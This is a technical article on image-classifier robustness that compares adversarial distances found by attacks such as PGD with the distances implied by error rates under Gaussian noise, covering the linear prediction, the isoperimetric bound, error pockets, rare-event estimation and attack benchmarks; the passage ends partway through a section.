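# Comparing the measured adversarial distances of trained networks with the distances their error rates under Gaussian noise imply

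## What does an error rate under noise predict about the nearest error?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a neural network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would alter the label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see.

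Two small networks that classify handwritten digits had a 0% error rate on images with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to every pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Yet deliberate changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel made both networks misclassify every image. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the errors lie in "pockets" of image space that are close to nearly every image but so small that random sampling almost never lands in one.

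Adversarial examples may be no closer than we should expect from the mistakes classifiers make on noisy images. Strong enough noise does cause errors, and if it causes one once in a hundred tries, the nearest error cannot be very far away. We can therefore use the error rate under noise to predict the distance to the nearest error. The prediction is exact for the simplest kind of classifier, while for all others there is a weaker result that applies to slightly different images. Several groups have since computed the predicted distance for trained networks and compared it with the distance at which deliberate searches find errors.

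### The terms

The central study, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019; listed in the ICML 2019 proceedings with Gilmer as first author), describes a classifier by its *error set*, the set of all inputs it labels wrongly. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The error set is a region of that space. By convention, a perturbed image keeps the correct label of the original. This is sensible for small changes and for noise that leaves the picture recognisable, but not for perturbations large enough that they could turn a frog into a truck.

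A *clean image* is an unaltered test image. A *noisy image* is a clean image with a random number added to each pixel value, where the numbers are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The *noise error rate* μ is the probability that the classifier mislabels a noisy copy of a given clean image. It depends on the image as well as the classifier, so the same network can have a μ of 20% for one photograph and nearly zero for another.

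Distance here means Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Nobody can compute the exact distance from an image to the error set of a large network, so researchers run an *attack*, an algorithm that searches for a small perturbation that causes an error. A common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the network's loss in small steps while staying within a set distance of the original image. The *measured distance* is the length of the smallest error-causing perturbation that an attack finds.

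An ordinarily trained network learns from clean images, a noise-trained network learns from images with added Gaussian noise, and an adversarially trained network learns from images that an attack perturbs during training.

### A flat boundary

Take a linear classifier with two classes. It computes a score w·x + b from the pixel values x, using fixed weights w and a constant b, and picks the class by the sign of the score. The boundary between the classes is flat and perpendicular to w. Around a correctly classified image x₀ the error set is therefore a *half-space*, everything on the far side of the boundary, and the nearest error lies at the distance

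D = |w·x₀ + b| / ‖w‖.

Now add Gaussian noise ε to the image. Whether the noisy copy crosses the boundary depends on a single number, namely how far the noise has pushed the image straight towards the boundary. Movement parallel to the boundary makes no difference, however large it is. Write u for the direction of length 1 that points from x₀ to the boundary at a right angle. The push is then u·ε, a weighted sum of independent normal variables with variance σ² each. Such a sum is itself normal, and its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared entries of u, which is just σ², because u has length 1. So all 3,072 random numbers boil down to one normal variable with the same σ, and

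μ = P(u·ε > D) = Φ(−D/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Solving for D gives

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

This is the *implied distance*. (The minus sign is there because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative when μ is below one half.) *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) does the same calculation for a two-class linear classifier. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) uses the same projection for noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. The standard deviation of the noise along u then replaces σ, and the strength of the noise in all other directions does not affect the distance.

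Ford and colleagues give an example with an error rate of μ = 0.01 under noise with σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, a linear classifier with this error rate has an error at distance 0.23. A typical noisy copy is at distance 5.54, because each of the n = 3,072 pixel values contributes about σ² to the squared length of the noise, which makes the length about σ√n. The classifier therefore gets 99% of perturbations of about that length right but has an error about 24 times closer. If the change of 0.23 were spread evenly across all pixel values, each would move by about 0.004, roughly one step on the usual 256-level scale.

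The nearest error seems surprisingly close compared with the typical length of the noise because the input has many dimensions. The implied distance does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the typical length of the noise grows with its square root. In three dimensions, the same noise has a typical length of only 0.17, less than the 0.23 to the boundary, so the nearest error would not seem surprisingly close. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary and does not move the input toward it.

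*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports this effect in a linear support vector machine trained to tell handwritten fours from fives, with every image scaled to length 1. The smallest perturbation that flipped the label had an average length of 0.08. Random perturbations had to reach an average length of 0.97 before 1% of them flipped it. These random perturbations had a fixed length, so they were not quite Gaussian, but this makes little difference in high dimensions. For images of 784 pixels, the formula gives a ratio of √784/2.33, or 12, between the two lengths, and the rounded averages also give about 12.

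The implied distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. With σ fixed at 0.1, cutting μ from 1% to 0.1% moves the nearest error of a linear classifier from 0.23 to 0.31, and at one error in a million the distance is still only 0.48. A distance of 1 would require an error rate below 10⁻²³. A classifier that is 99.9% correct under noise can therefore still have errors very close to the image, and a linear classifier with that accuracy must have them.

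With more than two classes, the formula is slightly off even for linear scores. A ten-class linear classifier has one score per class and picks the highest, so its error set is a union of nine half-spaces, one per wrong class. All nine contribute to μ, so the implied distance is a bit too short. The gap is limited because at least one of the nine must account for a ninth of the errors or more. At μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the nearest error is between 0.23 and 0.31 away.

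### Any boundary, but noisy images

The boundary of a neural network is not flat, so the first step of the derivation above fails. We can use a theorem about the Gaussian distribution instead, but its result concerns a different question.

Fix any error set E at all, with noise error rate μ, and widen it by adding every point within a distance r of it. How much more of the noise does the widened set catch? The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Sudakov and Tsirelson and, independently, Borell proved in the 1970s, gives a minimum:

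P(a noisy copy lies within r of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ),

with equality when E is a half-space. It is a relative of the old fact that, of all plots of land with a given area, the round one needs the least fence. Here probability under the noise stands in for area, and the shape that gains least from widening is the half-space.

When r equals the implied distance, −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the two terms inside the bracket cancel and the right-hand side becomes Φ(0) = ½. At least half of all noisy copies therefore lie within the implied distance of an error, so the median distance from a noisy copy to the error set is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). (If μ is one half or more, the median is zero.) Ford and colleagues derive this *isoperimetric bound*, which assumes nothing about the classifier, and apply it to trained networks.

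If a network mislabels 1% of noisy copies (μ = 0.01) at σ = 0.1, then at least 9% of the copies lie within r = 0.1 of an error, at least half within 0.23, and at least 99% within 0.47. These bounds hold for any network with that error rate, however it was designed or trained.

The linear prediction and the isoperimetric bound both use the expression −σΦ⁻¹(μ), but they apply to different images. The *linear prediction* is that the nearest error to the clean image lies at the implied distance. This is exact for a two-class linear classifier. For any other classifier it is a guess, and the nearest error can be closer or farther away. The isoperimetric bound is a theorem, but it applies to the noisy copies, and the clean image is not a typical noisy copy because it lies at the centre of the cloud, 5.54 away from nearly all of them. If the errors fill a half-space, this makes no difference, because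 noise is as likely to push the image towards the flat boundary as away from it, so the median noisy copy is exactly as far from an error as the clean image is. With a curved boundary, the two distances can be very different.

### Error sets that break the prediction

The table compares three error sets for images with 3,072 pixel values. Each set has an error rate of 1% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, so the implied distance is 0.233 for all three. The last column gives the *distance ratio*, the measured distance divided by the implied one, assuming the attack finds the nearest error.

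| Error set | Nearest error to the clean image | Median distance from a noisy copy to an error | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half-space | 0.233 | 0.233 | 1 |
| Everything outside a ball around the clean image | 5.71 | 0.165 | 24.5 |
| The same, plus a tiny ball of errors near the clean image | 0.05 | 0.165 | 0.21 |

In the second row, the classifier is right everywhere within some radius of the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond it, with the radius set so that 1% of noisy copies fall outside. The squared length of the noise, divided by σ², follows a chi-square distribution with mean n and variance 2n, a standard fact that the course notes *High-Dimensional Geometry and Probability* use to show that Gaussian noise concentrates in a thin shell. For n = 3,072, the length of the noise has a median of 5.54 and a standard deviation of only about 0.07, and the top 1% begins at 5.71.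 The nearest error is therefore 5.71 from the clean image, almost 25 times the linear prediction of 0.23.

Half of the noisy copies, however, are at least 5.54 from the center of the ball and need to move no more than about 0.165 to leave it. That distance has to be within the bound of 0.233, and it is clearly below it. In both cases the 1% of errors begins about 2.33 standard deviations from the mean, but the standard deviation of the noise's length is smaller than that of its component in a single direction by a factor of √2.

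For a given error rate under noise, the nearest error is as far as possible from the clean image when the errors fill everything outside a ball centred on that image. If the nearest error is at distance d, all errors lie outside a ball of radius d, so noise must land outside that ball at least as often as it causes errors. Therefore, at these values of μ, σ and n, no classifier can have its nearest error farther than 5.71 from the clean image. The noise error rate alone places no other limit on this distance, and this one is far too loose to explain adversarial examples.

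In the third row, the implied distance is wrong in the opposite direction. This row keeps the large ball and adds a second, tiny region of errors inside it, a ball of radius 0.05 whose centre is 0.1 from the clean image. The nearest error is now 0.05 away, less than a quarter of the implied distance. The noise error rate rises by less than 10⁻⁵⁶⁰⁰, because a ball that small has almost no volume in 3,072 dimensions, wherever it is placed. No feasible amount of random sampling would find it. For the median noisy copy, the nearest error is still at the edge of the large ball, which is much closer than the tiny region.

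Szegedy and colleagues had this picture in mind when they described errors as lying in pockets, and they compared the errors to the rational numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the comparison with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers and is wrong only on the rationals. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier never errs in testing, but there are errors arbitrarily close to every point. Its error rate under noise is 0, which implies an infinite distance to the nearest error, while the true distance is zero.

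Some classifiers used in practice also have pockets, though less extreme ones. Fawzi and colleagues also trained support vector machines on the fours and fives, using a radial basis function kernel, which can draw strongly curved boundaries. They note that such a classifier often gives one class a few "small pockets" and assigns the rest of the space to the other. For images of the second class, no amount of random noise may produce a 1% error rate, so they report no noise figures for these machines. Their search for deliberate perturbations still succeeded, at an average distance of 0.16 for one version and 0.32 for another.

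Mathematically, then, a trained network need not match the linear prediction. At μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the distance ratio for a CIFAR-10 image could be anything from 0 to 24.5, so it is interesting that some networks come out near 1. Individual images do depart from the prediction, in both directions. Ford and colleagues show one image from CIFAR-10 and one from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and for each they count only errors into one particular wrong class. On the CIFAR-10 image, PGD found such an error at 0.159, while their half-space prediction was 0.081. (One of their printed numbers must be wrong, because the stated error rate of 0.21% at σ = 0.04 implies 0.115, but the error found is farther out than either figure.) On the ImageNet image, a panda that the network took for a miniature poodle in 0.1% of noisy copies, the prediction was 0.246 and the attack found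 a "poodle" at 0.189. The panda is stronger evidence of a departure from the prediction, because the attack did find an error closer than predicted, while on the CIFAR-10 image it may have missed a closer one.

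## How are the measured and the implied distance obtained?

The comparison needs an implied and a measured distance for every image. To get the implied distance, researchers could add the same amount of noise to every image. The trouble is that at any one σ some images produce no errors in thousands of tries, while others fail most of the time. Ford and colleagues therefore fix the error rate at 1% and ask how much noise each image needs to reach it. In outline, the procedure for one image is:

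1. Choose a σ, add noise of that strength to the image many times, and count how often the network errs.
2. Raise σ if the network errs on fewer than 1% of the noisy copies and lower it if it errs on more, until the rate is 1%.
3. Multiply this σ by 2.33, which is −Φ⁻¹(0.01), to get the implied distance.
4. Run an attack on the clean image and record the length of the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
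5. Divide the measured distance by the implied one.

Step 2 assumes that more noise means more errors. This is true if moving further from the image in a fixed direction never turns an error back into a correct answer, which seems reasonable for moderate noise.

For step 4, Ford and colleagues ran PGD with a limit of 1 on the length of the perturbation, so no measured distance in their plots exceeds 1. A linear classifier with an error at distance 1 reaches a 1% error rate at σ = 0.43. If an image reaches that error rate only at a larger σ, its implied distance is greater than 1, and its distance ratio comes out below 1 even if the linear prediction is exactly right. The limit also caps the ratio for images whose nearest error is farther away than the linear prediction. For example, an image that reaches 1% at σ = 0.2 has an implied distance of 0.47, so its ratio cannot exceed 2.1, however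 far away its nearest error is.

Each point in the plots shows the median σ and the median measured distance for a group of 50 test images, with error bars from the 25th to the 75th percentile. Medians are a sensible choice because a few images at the cut-off of 1 do not change them, but they are equally insensitive to a few very small distances. The twelve images with the closest errors in a group could have errors at almost no distance without changing the point or its error bar. The plot could therefore miss pockets of errors even if they existed near a fifth of all images.

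Images that the network misclassifies without noise have σ = 0 and a measured distance of 0. They lie at the origin, which fits the linear prediction and any other proportional relationship, so they provide no information about the distance ratio and are best left out of it. They make up about 5% of the test images for the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and about a quarter for the ImageNet networks.

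Both measurements must also cover the same errors. For the panda in the previous section, the predicted distance of 0.246 covered only "miniature poodle" errors. When Ford and colleagues let the attack target any wrong class, it found an "indri" (a lemur) error at 0.024, about a tenth of that distance. This shouldn't be compared directly with 0.246, because the noise error rate for all wrong classes together is higher than for miniature poodle errors alone. Still, a linear classifier with an error at 0.024 would mislabel 38% of noisy copies at the σ of 0.08 used for this image.

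### Sampling error

μ is estimated from a count of errors. If a network errs on 10 of 1,000 noisy copies, the 95% confidence interval for μ runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At σ = 0.1, this gives an implied distance between 0.21 and 0.26, or about 10% either way. With 100 errors in 10,000 copies, the range narrows to between 0.225 and 0.240. When μ is fixed and σ is adjusted to match, the uncertainty is in σ instead, but it has the same relative effect on the implied distance.

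Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, found that error-rate estimates for small MNIST (handwritten digit) and CIFAR-10 networks needed around 10,000 noisy copies per image to stabilise. They also estimate the error rate by linearising the network, but that method is no use here because it assumes what the comparison is meant to test. For a median over 50 images, 1,000 copies of each are probably enough, since the sampling errors of different images are independent and largely cancel, but claims about a single image need more.

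If no copy produces an error, the test gives only a lower limit on the implied distance. Zero errors in 1,000 copies are compatible with a μ of up to 0.3%, so at σ = 0.1 the implied distance is at least 0.27. Zero errors in 100,000 copies raise the limit to only 0.40. The simple remedy is to increase the noise until errors appear, as Ford and colleagues' procedure does. For a very robust image, though, this may take so much noise that the picture is no longer recognisable, and the convention that it keeps its label is no longer reasonable.

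### Very rare errors

The alternative is to keep the noise weak and estimate a tiny μ by a more efficient method than counting. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapts multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. Physicists devised the method around 1950 to study particles passing through shielding.

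Webb and colleagues score how close the network is to an error by taking the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the right class, which is negative as long as the network is right. They draw, say, 10,000 noisy copies and keep the 1,000 with the highest scores. The lowest of these scores becomes the first level. They duplicate the kept copies until there are 10,000 again and move each one at random many times, rejecting any move that takes its score below the level. This gives a fresh sample of copies above the first level, and the top tenth of these sets the second level. Each round multiplies the estimated error rate by 0.1. When the level reaches zero, the last factor is the fraction of copies that are errors. An error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ takes about ten rounds to estimate, whereas plain sampling would need 10¹⁰ copies to produce one error on average.

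Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already checked 500 properties of this network by exact methods, and it could violate 172 of them. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws missed 8 of these violations, while splitting found them all, typically in 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes. Splitting also worked on a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, where its estimates matched those from plain sampling wherever plain sampling was feasible.

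Since the true error rate may be zero, the procedure needs a floor below which it stops and returns zero. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set the floor at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, an error rate that low implies a distance of only 2.2.

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a variant that discards only the lowest-scoring copy at each step and replaces it with a randomly moved duplicate of a survivor. The number of network runs it needs grows with log(1/μ), whereas plain sampling needs a number proportional to 1/μ. For two ImageNet networks, the method needed about 1,000 to 1,500 runs to decide whether the error rate around an image was below 10⁻¹⁵. That test used uniform noise, but the method also handles Gaussian noise. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness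 Estimation* (2023) adds the network's gradients, which the earlier estimators ignore, to make the search more efficient.

These estimates do not have to be very precise here, because at an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, being wrong by a factor of ten changes the implied distance by less than 4%. A worse problem is that splitting follows the score towards errors, so it can miss a region that the score does not lead to. Tit and colleagues compared their method with an exact verifier on 225 cases involving small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. In nine of them, the verifier rejected the network but the sampler passed it, estimating the probability of a violation at below 10⁻⁵⁰. They attribute this to too high a threshold. But these networks have only five inputs, and a region that rare would typically measure about 10⁻¹⁰ of the input range on each side, so it seems more likely that the sampler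 never reached the violations.

### Attacks that overshoot

Sampling error can make the implied distance too large or too small, but attack error can only make the measured distance too large. The nearest error may be closer than the one an attack finds, so each attack returns an upper bound on the true minimum distance (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026, in *Adversarial Frontiers*). A distance ratio well below 1 is therefore solid evidence of an error closer than the linear prediction, provided that the noise estimate is sound, but a ratio above 1 may only mean that the attack was weak.

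Masked gradients are a well-known reason that the measured distance can be too large. Some defences make the gradient of the loss vanish or point in useless directions, so an attack that follows the gradient fails even though errors are close by. The measured distance then rises, while the error rate under noise, which does not depend on gradients, stays the same. Ford and colleagues tested several such published defences for ImageNet, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the input, and found no improvement in Gaussian noise. For such a network, a high ratio of measured to implied distance results from the failed attack.

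Another drawback of PGD with a fixed limit is that it looks for any error within the limit, not the closest one. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measures distances with such attacks by running them repeatedly. It doubles the limit after a failure and halves it after a success until it has bracketed the distance, then narrows the bracket by binary search.

*Minimum-norm attacks* look for the closest error directly. The main ones work as follows:

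- DeepFool replaces the network by its linear approximation at the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a penalty for being classified correctly, and tries different weights for the penalty.
- DDN (decoupled direction and norm) takes its direction from the gradient and sets the length separately. It shortens the perturbation slightly whenever the current point is an error and lengthens it otherwise.
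- FAB (fast adaptive boundary) also steps to a linearised boundary, but pulls each step back towards the original image.
- FMN (fast minimum-norm) follows the gradient within a radius that it shrinks towards the best perturbation so far after a success and expands after a failure.

Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks with the same computing budget. They scored each attack against the smallest distance that any attack found for each image, so a score of 100 means the attack matched that distance on every image. The table gives the ℓ2 scores of the best implementation of each attack on three CIFAR-10 networks, leaving out implementations that fooled the network on fewer than 90% of the images. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

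| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network | Network with masked gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 96.6 | 83.2 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| FMN | 97.6 | 96.4 | 83.7 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 95.6 | 1.4 |
| PGD | 96.1 | 94.9 | 80.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0 | 95.5 | 79.0 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |

The scores are not distances, but their definition allows a rough translation. For the images that the network classifies correctly, the score amounts to

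(ε₀ − d) / (ε₀ − d*),

where d is the attack's average distance, d* is the average of the smallest known distances, and ε₀ is the smallest known distance for the most robust image. (Distances above ε₀ count as ε₀.) Suppose that ε₀ is four times d*. A score of 98 then means distances that are 6% too long on average, and DeepFool's 67 on the undefended network means distances about twice as long as necessary. DeepFool alone could thus turn a true distance ratio of 1 into 2, whereas the choice among the other attacks would hardly matter on that network.

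It matters a great deal under masked gradients. The versions of FAB and DeepFool in the table found errors that were much too far away, and their success rates gave little sign of this because they still fooled that network on more than 90% of the images.

An attack's score also depends on its implementation. On the undefended network, five implementations of PGD scored between 51 and 96, and one library's version of FMN scored 66, while the original scored 98. PGD can evidently come close to the best attacks, but if a paper reports only "PGD", readers can't tell how close it came.

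Different attacks do best on different images, so it is safest to run several and keep the smallest distance for each image. Scionis and colleagues chose combinations of attacks this way and tested them on 13 defended networks that had played no part in the choice. On a similar scale for ℓ2, their largest combination scored between 98.4 and nearly 100, while AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, scored between 93.7 and nearly 100. A score of 100 means only that no attack in the pool did better.

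### Exact distances

Only a proof can show that there is no closer error. Ford and colleagues note that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, meaning that with every known method the computing time can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. An exact computation is possible for very small networks. If a network uses only piecewise linear operations, its error set has flat faces, and mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers) can find the nearest point.

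*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) applies this to an MNIST classifier with two layers of 20 neurons and about 95% accuracy, to estimate its error rate under Gaussian noise with σ between 0.2 and 0.3. The program finds the most probable error, which is also the nearest, because the noise density falls with distance. It then cuts away the half-space beyond that point, finds the nearest remaining error, and repeats. It would stop after one point for a two-class linear classifier and after at most nine for a ten-class one. For this network the number of points is "huge", so the error set is certainly not a single half-space. That does not show how far the network's distance ratio is from 1, because most of the points may contribute almost nothing to the error rate.

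For somewhat larger networks, verifiers can prove that there is no error within a certain distance, without finding the exact distance to the nearest one. That distance then lies between the verifier's lower bound and the attack's upper bound, and the gap can be wide. Tit and colleagues ran the verifier DeepPoly on MNIST networks, allowing every pixel to change by up to a fixed amount. It certified 82% of images for changes of up to 0.015 but only 22% for changes of up to 0.1. At 0.1, their sampler found no sign of errors for 85% of the images. Many of the images that DeepPoly did not certify, but for which the sampler found no sign of errors, may have errors too rare for sampling to find, or may have no errors even though the verifier could not prove it.

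### Clipping, scale and norm

Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, but Gaussian noise can push them outside this range. If an experimenter clips the noisy image back into range, the noise is no longer Gaussian and the formula for the implied distance is no longer exact, even for a linear classifier. On a black pixel, for instance, clipping sets all negative noise to zero. The clipped noise has a standard deviation of only 0.58σ and brightens the pixel by 0.4σ on average. This can change the implied distance considerably for images with large black or white areas, such as those in MNIST.

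Attacks usually have to stay within the range, as in both benchmarks above. This can only lengthen the measured distance, because it rules out some perturbations. The cleanest comparison would leave both the noise and the attack unclipped. If the attack clips, the measured distance should be the length of the perturbation after clipping, which is what *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports.

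Saving noisy images as compressed files can distort the error rate more than clipping does. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained ImageNet network on images with severe Gaussian noise. It classified 57% correctly when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% on a public version of the noisy images saved as JPEG files. An error rate from such files reflects compression as well as noise, so the implied distance would be much too short.

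The pixel scale doesn't affect the ratio of the two distances as long as both use the same scale. Noise with σ = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is the same as noise with σ = 25.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. But many networks first divide each colour channel by its own standard deviation. If the noise is added before this step and the adversarial distance is measured after it, the ratio is meaningless.

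Many robustness results use the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and these do not translate into ℓ2 distances. A limit of ε on each of n pixel values allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to ε√n. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) uses this to convert a limit of 3/255 on 224 × 224-pixel images into a maximum length of about 5, but the nearest error in ℓ2 may be far closer.

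The noise error rate does not determine the ℓ∞ distance, even for a linear classifier. For such a classifier, the ℓ∞ distance is |w·x₀ + b| divided by the sum of the absolute weights, whereas the ℓ2 distance is |w·x₀ + b| divided by the length of w. An ℓ2 distance of 0.233 on a CIFAR-10 image can therefore correspond to an ℓ∞ distance anywhere from 0.004, if all weights have the same magnitude, to 0.233, if the classifier depends on a single pixel value.

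### Varying the noise

For a two-class linear classifier, −σΦ⁻¹(μ) is the distance to the boundary, so it is the same at every σ. One can check whether the implied distance stays constant, without running an attack, by measuring μ at several noise levels. Ford and colleagues compare the measured and implied distances on clean images at only one error rate, 1%, so their comparison cannot show whether the implied distance changes with σ.

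The check easily detects some curved boundaries. For the classifier from the previous section that is wrong everywhere outside a ball around the clean image, the implied distance falls from about 0.6 at σ = 0.095 to 0.233 at σ = 0.1. It reaches zero at σ = 0.103 because half of the noisy copies then fall outside the ball.

With more than two classes, some drift in the implied distance is normal even if every boundary is flat. Han and colleagues derive the exact error rate for this case, which depends on the distances to the boundaries and the angles between them. If nine mutually perpendicular boundaries all lie 0.3 from the image, the implied distance is 0.28 at σ = 0.05, 0.23 at σ = 0.1 and 0.02 at σ = 0.2, where the network mislabels nearly half of the noisy copies. This example is extreme, since one boundary is usually closer than the rest, and Han and colleagues find that the boundaries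 of real networks are far from perpendicular. Still, because of this drift, a falling implied distance does not prove that a boundary is curved, and the check works best at low error rates.

A constant implied distance does not prove that a classifier is linear. A half-space with a tiny pocket of errors near the image would also give a nearly constant implied distance, because the pocket barely changes μ. Only an attack or an exact verifier can find the pocket.

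## How close do ordinarily trained classifiers come to the linear prediction?

The earliest comparisons worked in reverse, using the distance to the nearest error to predict a classifier's error rate under noise. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) did this for models trained on MNIST. It searched along the gradient of the loss for the smallest step that turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and used the lengths of these steps to predict the misclassification rate under Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.3. The predicted rates fitted the actual ones well, but this is a lenient test because it compares averages over a whole test set. The averages can agree even if a model misclassifies noisy versions of half of the images less often than predicted and the other half more often.

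### Random directions and random subspaces

Suppose again that a flat boundary lies at distance D from the image, and that u is the unit vector pointing straight at it. If we move from the image along another unit vector v, each unit of travel brings us u·v closer to the boundary. We therefore reach it after a distance of D/|u·v|, going backwards if u·v is negative.

For a random direction in d dimensions, u·v is close to a normal variable with standard deviation 1/√d, so the boundary is typically about √d times farther away than it is in the shortest direction. More exactly, the boundary is at least 1.48√d·D away along half of all random directions, because a standard normal variable is within 0.674 of zero half the time. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, that is 82 times D. The noise in the earlier example had a typical length of only 24 times D because it caused errors in only 1% of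 copies, and the boundary is much closer along the 1% of directions that reach it soonest than along the median direction.

An attacker can also be somewhere between random and fully informed. Suppose the attacker can only add m random patterns to the image, in any proportions. The perturbation then has to stay in a random m-dimensional subspace, and the best direction is the part of u that lies in this subspace. That part has an average squared length of m/d, so each unit of travel makes about √(m/d) units of progress along u, and the shortest perturbation that works has a length of about √(d/m)·D. This is D when m = d and again √d·D when m = 1. An attacker who controls only 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation about ten times as long as the best one.

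When m is large, it hardly matters which random subspace is drawn. A lemma in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) bounds the probability that a random subspace captures much less of u than expected. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the expected share of u's length is 0.10, and the probability of capturing less than 0.09 is at most about 0.1%.

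Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the √(d/m) law for linear classifiers and extended it to boundaries with small enough curvature. They tested it on LeNet, a small convolutional network, and on two larger ones, VGG-F and VGG-19. For each of 1,000 images, they drew a random subspace and used a method similar to DeepFool to look for the smallest perturbation that changed the label, first within the subspace and then without restriction. They divided the first length by the second and then by √(d/m), so a result of 1 means the law holds exactly.

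The table shows their averages and standard deviations. The last column is calculated for a single flat boundary at m/d = 1/100, assuming the usual input sizes for these networks.

| Network | m/d = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 | Flat boundary at 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.11 ± 0.32 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.02 ± 0.13 |
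| VGG-F (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |

Even a flat boundary gives an average above 1 when m is small, because an unlucky subspace lengthens the perturbation by more than a lucky one shortens it. One hundredth of an MNIST image's 784 dimensions is only about eight, so LeNet's 1.05 on MNIST is no evidence of curvature, and nearly all of the spread comes from the draw of the subspace. (Ten classes pull the average down a little, since an attacker with a bad subspace for one wrong class can try another.)

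The other three averages exceed what a flat boundary would give by about 7% for LeNet on CIFAR-10 and 4% for the VGG networks. With 1,000 images, chance can't explain gaps of that size. Either the boundaries bend slightly away from the image or the attack does slightly worse inside a subspace. The gaps are still small, given that nobody designed these networks to have flat boundaries.

The match is weaker evidence for the linear prediction than it looks. Fawzi and colleagues measured both lengths with the same kind of attack, so if it overestimated both by the same factor, the errors would cancel. The benchmark in the previous section showed that DeepFool can overestimate distances by a lot. The table is good evidence that the boundary the attack finds is nearly flat, but it doesn't rule out closer errors that the attack missed.

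The perturbations are also short compared with Gaussian noise. At m/d = 1/100, they are about 10 times as long as the distance to the nearest error. For a linear classifier with the VGG networks' input size, Gaussian noise that causes 1% errors is about 167 times that distance. The excess over 1 roughly doubles for the VGG networks between m/d = 1/16 and 1/100, and the table doesn't show how it changes for longer perturbations.

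The law does help explain why mostly random perturbations can be hard to see. In one example, VGG-F misclassifies a cauliflower as an artichoke. Noise in a single random direction has to be clearly visible to cause this, since √d is nearly 400, but choosing among ten random directions cuts the required length by a factor of about three. In another example, the perturbation could only combine the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions, which left one dimension in 228. The law predicts that this perturbation must be about 15 times longer than the shortest unrestricted one. A network labelled the altered image "pineapple", although the image still looked the same as the original.

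### Noise instead of a search

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) came closer to the comparison we want in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. They increased random noise until a fixed share of noisy copies changed label, then compared that amount of noise with the distance to the nearest error.

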